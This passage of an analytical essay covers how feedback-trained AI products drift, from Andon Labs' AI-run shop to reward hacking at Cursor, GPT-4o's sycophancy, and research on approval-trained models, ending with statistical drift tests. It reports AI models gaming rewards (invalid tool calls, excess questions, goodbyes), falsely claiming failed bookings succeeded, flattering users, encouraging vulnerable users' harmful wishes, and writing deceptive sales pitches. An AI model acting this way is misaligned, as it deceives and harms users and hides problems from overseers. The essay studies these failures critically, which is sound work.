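Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, opened a shop on a San Francisco shopping street in April 2026. Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, manages it. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. According to Fortune (2026), Luna hired two full-time workers, who are formally Andon Labs employees with guaranteed pay.

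Some evidence suggests that Luna is harder to persuade than Claudius. Luna gave a free sweatshirt to a customer who offered to make a YouTube video about the shop in return for a discount, but refused when an NBC News reporter tried the same approach to get a candle. PYMNTS reported both incidents, but two requests are too few to show how often such offers work.

The shop sells tungsten cubes too, this time above cost. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that each one cost $162 and sold for $225. Luna took the emails, calls and Google reviews asking about the cubes as a sign of real demand, though it admitted there was little sales data. But people can ask about a cube without buying one, and those who had read about Project Vend might do it for fun. Luna's account is also unreliable. It listed tea among the shop's popular products, although PYMNTS had reported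 that the shop didn't sell any.

The shop's other problems look more like poor management than manipulation. *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article in Spider's Web that draws on the New York Times, reports an employee's claim that Luna was constantly ordering candles. Scheduling mistakes closed the shop for several days. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna forgot a policy it had written and, in August, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The returning discount codes showed the same weakness, since a rule in an agent's notes has no effect if the agent doesn't consult it.

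Early losses came to about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. If it meant $500 in sales, the estimate was much too low. Luna told Sherwood News that it aimed for a margin in the mid-30s per cent, which would leave about $175 a day, and the rent alone is $250. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) still described the shop as having no customers and losing money fast.

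The founders told KTVU in April that a profit within three months was unlikely, and that they would switch to better models as these came out. Barmann (2026) argued in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose except to market Andon Labs. That may be unfair, since the experiment has exposed real mistakes, but publicity weakens it as a test. Many visitors come because an AI runs the shop, so their requests are a poor guide to what ordinary shoppers would buy.

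### Defences and the customers they silence

An owner could try to keep the rules secret so that manipulators don't know what to fake. Hardt and colleagues don't consider this a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. The supplier in the lemonade example wouldn't need to investigate, since anyone can guess that high ratings help a recipe. Other defences limit whose ratings count, but each excludes some honest people.

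A *verified purchase* rule accepts ratings only from people who bought the product. It stops the students at the rating screen, but not the Facebook reviewers, who bought what they reviewed. In He and colleagues' data, 98% of the reviews that Amazon deleted were verified purchases, compared with 96% of those it kept. At the kiosks, the rule would exclude anyone who shared a friend's bottle, as well as people who looked at the price and walked away. The chain needs the opinions of those who walked away to learn whether $5 is too much.

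*Weighting by history* gives more influence to customers with a long record of ratings. Suppose ten of the forty honest customers are newcomers who rate the batch 4 on average, while the thirty regulars average 6.67. If a newcomer's rating counts for a fifth of a regular's, the average rises from 6.0 to 6.5 without any cheating. Fourteen false tens from new accounts then raise it to 6.8, compared with 7.0 without weighting. But if the supplier recruits people with long histories, as the Amazon sellers did, the average rises to 7.6. The defence would then make the fraud more effective and remove most of the influence of the newcomers whom the recipe puts off.

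*A limit on one person's influence*, such as one rating per payment card for each batch, works well against a lone cheat. If the same person submitted all fourteen false tens, only one would count, and the average would be 6.1. A similar limit would have stopped an Anthropic employee from casting a whole department's votes. But somebody who buys lemonade for five colleagues could submit only one rating, and the limit would not stop fourteen recruits who each used their own card.

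The chain can reduce the harm to honest customers by separating the ratings that change the recipe from the ones a person reads. A message from an unverified newcomer saying the lemonade made her ill should probably not alter the amount of sugar automatically, but someone should still read it that day.

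## Language-model products trained on approval and sales

Claudius adjusted to its customers through notes that Anthropic's staff could read. Retraining a language model on customers' reactions produces no such notes, so the developer has to judge the model by its behaviour, often using those same reactions.

### From a reaction to a reward

A model can't learn from a thumbs-up until the developer turns it into a number, the *reward*. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor, the AI code editor, does this for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward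 for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. With rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 50%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

Training then uses a *policy gradient* method. The model chooses its actions partly at random, and the system adjusts the weights to make high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The calculation is only valid for actions chosen by the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions and collecting reactions to each one. In September 2025, each round took up to two hours.

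The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the improvement was having fewer bad ones to reject.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject each suggestion it shows. But most chatbot users never rate the replies they get, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict how a user would react to any reply, and use the prediction as the reward. This adds another source of error, because users can misjudge a reply and the reward model can also mispredict their reaction.

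### Composer's evasions

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that writes and edits code on a programmer's instructions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the loop. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version automatically and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The process takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

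In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these small gains. The first two measures also seem close to what the training rewards, so their gains are better evidence that the training loop increases the reward than that the code improved.

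The post also describes two cases of *reward hacking*, in which a system scores higher on its objective in a way that doesn't serve the intended aim. One involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

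Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. A broken call gets the example discarded, which is worth 0, so it has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. The model learns nothing directly from discarded examples, but each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely, which makes everything else the model might do more likely, including a broken call.

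The arithmetic is the same as for Tab, where a reward of 0 for showing nothing taught the model when not to make a suggestion. Cursor chose that zero on purpose, but Composer's came from a rule for cleaning up data. The team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, so a broken call in the example would earn −1, which is worse than trying. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they noticed the problem.

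The other case was harder to recognise because the behaviour, asking clarifying questions, is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not penalise asking too many. The team was monitoring how often Composer edited code, saw the rate falling and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

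The post doesn't specify the new reward, but a small penalty for each question would work in principle. If a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question −0.3, asking is better only when the edit has less than a 35% chance of being good. If the penalty is too high, the model will guess when it should ask.

Both evasions would have been drift if they had lasted. Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because the model can learn to exploit every part of the system that collects and processes reactions. But they argue that the hacking is more likely to be caught. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, whereas real users want to get their work done and will object, so each hack in effect produces a bug report.

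The part of this argument about simulations is well supported. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that models can sometimes detect that they are in a simulated environment and try tricks there that raise their reward. Cursor also reported reward hacking when it trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks. The model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program, and it sometimes recovered the answer from leftover files.

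Jackson and colleagues say that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it leads to a better model "by definition". That is correct, but Goodhart's law applies when the reward doesn't. In the two Composer cases, users may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance did not lower the reward. Cursor caught the falling edit rate because its staff were tracking a separate number.

### The GPT-4o update

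In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong with the April update to ChatGPT. Like Composer, ChatGPT's models learn from rewards, but OpenAI combines several, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its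 main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen suddenly. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs-ups | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once thumbs-ups make up more than a third of the reward. A developer who tested a 20% weight and saw no harm could easily conclude that the new reward was safe.

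OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed one change at a time. The thumbs data likely contributed, but it is unclear how much.

The GPT-4o update passed most of its checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally had good results, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, not flattery of users who meant no harm.

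Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. A model that had learned to win approval without becoming more useful would still have passed. The testers had less data, but their judgement was independent of the training reward.

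OpenAI also had the kind of written reference that the lemonade chain's owner needed. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But writing this down didn't help, because nobody had built a release test for sycophancy.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and that behaviour problems could block a release even if the A/B results were good.

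OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it still had the old version and could see the problem within days. The change was large and affected everybody. If each update had made the model a little more flattering, users and staff would have found the change harder to notice.

### Targeting the 2%

A model could also behave badly with only a few of its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval can cause this. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and trained it on ratings from users simulated by language models. In each round, the model talked to the users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for especially good or bad conversations, and learned to produce more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the others.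 The next round used the updated model.

The conversations covered four situations:

- a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use
- a user asks for help booking a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see
- a user asks whether to try something harmful for the first time
- a user asks about a political issue

When every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four situations. The therapist encouraged drug use, and the booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. The team admits that the third situation was unrealistic, because simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and could then give better ratings.

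In the more important experiment, only a small share of the therapy chatbot's users were vulnerable. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users were described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

To illustrate the incentive, suppose a product has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 980 approve only of good advice.

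| What the model does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 20 |
| Gives everyone good advice | 980 |
| Encourages the 20 and gives the rest good advice | 1,000 |

Once the model gives good advice to everyone, it can raise approval further only by telling gullible users from the rest. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say who was gullible and other cues in the user's background distinguished the groups.

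Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, making it look safer than it was. Second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant stopped making false claims of success and learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather.

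That replacement makes sense, because a filter removes only what its judge recognises. A judge can easily identify a false claim that a flight is booked, but a question about the weather could be ordinary politeness. A user without a ticket would also find out at the airport, while one persuaded to stay at home might never learn that the tool had failed.

Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language largely failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original, because the test questions contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable check, since it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

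These results are from small models, although the team found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The more serious limitation is that all the ratings came from simulated users. The team told these users what kinds of reply to reward, so the experiment can show what a model learns from such users, but not how common they are in real life.

### Are real users harder to fool?

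Williams and colleagues' results show three situations in which developers would not receive bug reports like Cursor's. The booking assistant's users couldn't see the failure. The AI therapist's vulnerable users were pleased with replies that harmed them. Even if someone had noticed that harm, these users' reactions would have made up only 2% of the data, and the other 98% would have come from satisfied people.

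Programmers are in a better position than any of these users. Code usually runs or fails, and Composer's reward depends partly on whether an edit stays in the project, which is more informative than a quick thumbs-up. Cursor's argument is therefore fairly convincing for faults that appear soon. It is weaker for a fault such as a security flaw that appears a year later, because Composer generally gets its feedback within an hour.

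A test on real users of Meta's AI chatbot is less favourable to the argument. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies users would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

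| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye, which is an example of causal Goodhart. In some conversations, the version with the highest weight said goodbye in every reply, whatever the user wrote. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

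If real users disliked the goodbyes, the objective did not record it. About one reply in a thousand got a heart, so the data looked the same whether a goodbye irritated a user or got no reaction. As with Composer's broken calls, a bad result carried no penalty. The researchers found the hack by reading the conversations.

However, the goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If they double the chance of a heart and appear in about 2% more replies, they add only about 2% to the total. Most of the rest probably came from the model's more cheerful tone. It is harder to say whether that was a hack, because users may really have preferred it. But the helpfulness score, from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements, got worse as the hearts increased.

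The 28% gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, and the margin of error puts it between about 1% and 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

### *Moloch's Bargain*

Customers often have to decide whether to buy before checking what the seller says, so sales may not be a safer objective than hearts, even though customers risk their own money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users, and tested whether the models became less honest. The title refers to competition that rewards everyone for sacrificing something they value.

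In the sales experiment, a model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote two one-paragraph pitches, with instructions to stay true to the description. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty customers, who each chose one pitch. The customers were based on short character profiles, some taken from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, with two methods. *Rejection fine-tuning* trained the model on whichever pitch the majority preferred and discarded the other. *Text feedback* did the same, but also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The trained models then competed with the original models on 1,024 new products, and El and Zou used GPT-4o to check each pitch for misrepresentation.

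In one example, the untrained model advertised a watch case without naming its material. After text feedback, the model called the case silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. A simulated customer who saw only the two pitches could not have known that the detail had been added.

El and Zou presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They report in the abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the full results are less striking.

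| Model | Training | Choices won against the untrained model | Pitches flagged before | Pitches flagged after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

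The abstract pairs the 6.3% sales figure from rejection fine-tuning with the 14.0% deception figure from text feedback. The deception figure for rejection fine-tuning is 5.7%, and the sales figure for text feedback is 5.9%. The abstract's election figures also come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

Each customer had to choose one of two pitches for the same product, and the trained model's pitch won about 56% of the time. The 6.3% is its lead over an even split, in percentage points, rather than an increase in sales. Real shoppers can decline to buy, so such a pitch might raise a shop's sales by much more or much less than 6%.

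The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times. It flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained Llama model's 1,024 pitches, and 28, 26 and 26 of the 1,024 from the model trained with text feedback. The whole rise therefore comes from one of the three checks.

Qwen's deception rose by 57%, while the share of choices it won barely moved from 50%. The rise amounts to about five extra deceptive pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. If it is real, the model became less honest and gained almost nothing.

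The evidence for some effect is stronger than these rows suggest. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation again rose for both models under both methods, so it rose in all eight comparisons, although these are not independent. The largest absolute rise was for Llama with text feedback, from 2.44% to 3.58%, and all three checks showed an increase. That model also won 57.1% of choices.

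On social media, text feedback increased the share of Qwen's posts that contained disinformation from 1.66% to 4.79%, a change too large to put down to chance. It reduced Llama's share from 7.78% to 5.53%. Whether winning over an audience makes a model less truthful therefore depends on the model, the task and the audience.

It is also uncertain what GPT-4o was detecting. For the sales task, it was asked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than only whether the pitch contradicted the product description. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements on 18 of 20 sales pitches, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

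El and Zou ran one test on people, in which they showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% from the simulated customers. The test of statistical significance treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them and about 19 people judged each pair, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

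This is fair evidence that the trained pitches persuade people, but it doesn't show whether people would penalise the false ones, since the participants never received a product. El and Zou suggest that real users could use outside knowledge to penalise invented claims. A buyer whose silicone watch case turns out to be plastic can return it or leave a bad review. If the training had counted returns, the model might have become more honest, at least about things a buyer can check. But a lemonade customer couldn't taste the difference if a drink labelled as having 55 g of sugar contained 60 g.

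### From simulated users to real ones

Both simulations assume that some people reward replies that mislead or harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this among real users of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They used automated classifiers to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. In others, it wrote the full text of intimate messages, which the user appeared to send.

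The most common severe problem was a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, found in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Some users who sent messages Claude had written for them regretted it at once. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs often acted on them, and most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain. Training on the ratings from such conversations would reward the replies that helped mislead them.

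The comparison is observational. People who rate a conversation may differ from those who don't, and personal conversations may attract more thumbs-ups whatever Claude says. In most cases, Sharma and colleagues also found only a potential for harm, because they could not follow users after the conversation. Still, their data makes the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' study more plausible than they were in 2024.

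The best-supported finding about deployed products is that training on user reactions can teach a model to raise its reward without helping anyone. Cursor and Meta both saw this happen with real users and reported it against their own interest. The GPT-4o case shows that a harmful change can also pass a company's tests and reach hundreds of millions of people, although the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data was only one of several possible causes. Only simulations have shown models singling out a vulnerable minority, or replacing a deception that was filtered out with a subtler one. Nearly all the evidence that competing for sales makes a model less honest also comes from simulations.

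The lack of reports of targeting in real products is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because companies mostly watch averages. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a model that exploited 2% of its users would have had slightly higher average approval than one that treated everyone well.

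## Statistical tests that detect a change

Since an average can hide harm to a few customers, the owner has to decide what to measure before choosing a test. There are four things to watch:

- the *inputs*, such as the weather and the mix of new and regular customers
- the system's own *choices* of recipe, price and stock
- the recorded *outcomes*, such as sales and ratings
- *direct checks* of the aim, such as measuring the sugar in a bottle or asking people near the kiosks who have stopped buying

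An alarm on any one of these can sound while the other three stay quiet.

| What happens at the lemonade chain | Only alarm | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|
| A festival brings many first-time customers, who buy and rate as the regulars do | Inputs | No |
| The system moves the sugar from 60 g to 66 g, and customers like both equally | Choices | Only if 66 g serves the aim less well |
| A rival opens next door and sales fall, though the lemonade is the same | Outcomes | No |
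| Worn dispensers add a little more sugar each week, while the system's log still records 60 g | Direct checks | Yes, because the label is now wrong |

Of the four measures, the system's choices and direct checks are the most relevant to drift. A record of choices shows whether the system's behaviour has changed, and a direct check shows whether the change leads away from the aim. Inputs and outcomes only give the owner a reason to look. Choices are also the easiest of the four to monitor, because the system already logs them. Composer's edit rate, for example, is a measure of its choices, and the fall in that rate led Cursor to the problem with its reward.

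### Control charts and cumulative sums

A *control chart* plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal level. Factories have used these charts for about a century.

Suppose 100 customers a day answer whether the lemonade was too sweet, and on average 20 say yes. Chance alone gives the daily number a standard deviation of 4, so limits set three standard deviations from the average are 8 and 32. If nothing changes, about 0.27% of days fall outside the limits, which means one false alarm every 370 days on average. If the recipe gets sweeter and the average rises by one standard deviation, to 24, the chance of a day above 32 is only 2.3%, so the alarm takes an average of 44 days to go off.

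The chart is slow because it judges each day separately. Two weeks of 25s and 26s would be very unlikely if the average were still 20, but they would never trigger it. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *m* − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is today's measurement and *m* is the normal level. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up, and the sum never goes below zero. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit, *h*. A common choice is to set *k* to half the shift that the owner wants to detect and *h* to five standard deviations, so here *k* is 2 and *h* is 20. Every day the sum changes by the number of "too sweet" answers minus 22. If the counts over nine days are 25, 22, 27, 21, 24, 28, 23, 26 and 25, the sum goes 3, 3, 8, 7, 9, 15, 16, 20, 23, and the alarm sounds on the ninth day, even though no daily count was close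 to 32. A second sum detects falls in the same way.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives the average number of observations before an alarm. The cumulative sums use *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, both in standard deviations.

| Shift in the average | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative sums |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 155 | 38 |
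| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative sums detect the change about four times as fast as the chart and raise fewer false alarms. The chart is slightly faster for very large shifts, so some factories run both. The average of 465 observations between false alarms is for an upward and a downward sum together. The upward sum alone raises a false alarm about every 931 observations, according to *XCHART Statement*, a manual page from the software company SAS Institute. The delay of 10 observations is the same with one sum or both.

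Any test that raises fewer false alarms will take longer to detect a real change, but with cumulative sums the added delay is fairly small. In the SAS tables, with a threshold of *h* = 4, false alarms come every 168 observations on average, and detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 8.4. With *h* = 6, false alarms come every 1,277 observations and detection takes 12.4. Each extra unit of *h* makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by two observations.

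These figures assume that the owner knows the normal level and the standard deviation exactly. In the textbook's simulation of the usual estimate of the standard deviation, from a trial period of 25 small samples, the estimate was too low about half the time and less than 90% of the true value about one time in ten. An estimate 10% too low would put the chart's limits at 2.7 true standard deviations, and false alarms would come every 144 days instead of every 370. If somebody adjusts the process after each false alarm, the product will vary more than if they had left it alone. The textbook credits the statistician W. Edwards Deming with naming this "tampering". A lemonade system that refitted its model after every alarm would do this automatically.

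The figures also assume that the measurements follow a bell curve. The software company SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL* page describes a simulation with strongly skewed data, in which the average wait for a false alarm fell from 370 observations to about 161 for cumulative sums and 55 for a control chart. The waits vary widely even with a bell curve. When the average was 370 observations, half of the false alarms came within 255. Both methods also treat each day as independent of the last, which would cause trouble for the lemonade chain during heatwaves.

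### The population stability index

Control charts and cumulative sums usually follow one number at a time. The owner may also want to know how often the kiosks charge each price. The *population stability index* (PSI) compares two sets of shares:

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the share of records in band *i* during the reference period, *a*ᵢ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the kiosks' prices were at first spread evenly over four bands but are now mostly in the higher ones.

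| Price band | Share at first | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| **Total** | | | **0.228** |

The index is therefore 0.23. It would also be 0.23 if the shares had moved the other way, with 40% in the lowest band and 10% in the highest, because the formula ignores the order of the bands. The index measures the size of the change in prices but doesn't show its direction.

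Banks use the population stability index to check whether current borrowers still resemble those whose data they used to build a credit model. By custom, a value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to an example in Lewis's 1994 work on credit scoring. Lewis didn't connect them to any particular size of shift or allow for chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, also objects that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

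When there are few records, chance alone can make the index large. If nothing has changed, the index averages roughly one less than the number of bands, divided by the number of records. With four bands and 40 records, that average is 0.075, and the index will exceed 0.1 about a quarter of the time. With 4,000 records, it will almost never exceed 0.01. Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 records in ten categories with no change, and the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of cases. With 500 records and a real shift whose true index was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases.

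The index measured the moderate shift accurately, so it is slightly unfair of them to treat the second result as a failure to detect it. The problem is the cut-off of 0.25, which doesn't establish whether a shift of 0.1 matters to a bank or a lemonade chain.

Their own statistic uses a tolerance that the owner sets in advance, for example that no category's share may move by more than 5 percentage points. The test then checks whether the data show a bigger change than that, rather than any change at all. In the price example, the shares of the lowest and highest bands have each moved by 15 points. With few records, the owner can't set a very small tolerance, because chance alone will move the shares by several points.

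### Adaptive windowing

All of these tests need a reference that somebody has chosen. *ADWIN*, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it for cases where nobody knows how fast the data will change. It keeps a window of recent observations and works as follows:

1. Add the newest observation to the window.
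2. Try the possible ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compare the two averages.
3. If any two averages differ by more than chance would explain, report a change and drop the oldest observations until no such difference remains.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows.

For observations between 0 and 1, the cautious version of the test reports a change when the averages differ by more than

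√( ln(4*n*/*δ*) / 2*m* )

where *n* is the number of observations in the window, *δ* is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁ for parts of size *n*₀ and *n*₁. If the older part has 400 answers about sweetness, the newer part has 100 and *δ* is 5%, the averages have to differ by 26 percentage points. With ten times as many answers in each part, 9 points are enough.

The lemonade chain would take longer to detect a change with ADWIN. After a year at 20% "too sweet", a rise to 24% would take about 54 days to exceed the threshold, compared with 10 for the cumulative sum. ADWIN is slower partly because it isn't given the normal level or the size of shift to look for, and has to allow for every possible split. But the chain can use it on a measurement it knows nothing about.

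### The moving reference

Suppose the system raises the price of lemonade by 1% a week, and the owner has set an alarm for any weekly increase above 5%. The alarm never sounds, but after a year the price is 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times what it was, so a $4 bottle costs $6.71. Comparing each price with that of four weeks earlier would not help, because the price rises only 4.1% in four weeks.

If the owner had compared each price with the launch price, the same 5% alarm would have gone off after five weeks, when the price reached $4.20. Checking the price against the written limit of $5.50 would have detected the rise in week 33.

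A more sophisticated test has the same problem if its reference moves. Suppose the shares in the four price bands had moved from 25% each to 10, 20, 30 and 40% in ten equal weekly steps. The PSI between one week and the next would stay below 0.003, although it would be 0.23 between the first week and the last. A cumulative sum can also miss a gradual change if somebody re-estimates the normal level from recent data. If the average number of "too sweet" answers rises by one a month and the owner resets *m* every month, the average excess stays below the allowance of 2. Within a year the average can rise from 20 to 32 with no alarm except by chance.

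ADWIN is somewhat better protected, because it keeps old observations until it detects a difference between them and newer ones. It would detect the rising price but then discard the oldest prices, so each alarm would reflect only a modest rise above recent levels. After several alarms, the window would no longer include the $4 price.

If a system retrains every night and compares each day's data with its latest training data, its reference moves every night, even if the owner never chose a moving reference. The test can then miss gradual change. Budweiser's tasters couldn't distinguish beers brewed five years apart, so they would have approved every step of a change that was obvious over twenty-one years.

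The safest reference doesn't depend on recent data. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes the manufacture of surgical tables in which nobody knew the normal diameter of certain holes. The textbook therefore derives the level and spread to monitor from the specification, 0.25 ± 0.01, and the cumulative sum raises an alarm at the ninth hole. The lemonade chain could likewise take its limits on sugar and price from the owner's written reference. Banks do use data as their reference, but from a fixed date. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* explains that they compare present borrowers with those from the time they developed the model.

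### Seasons and approved changes

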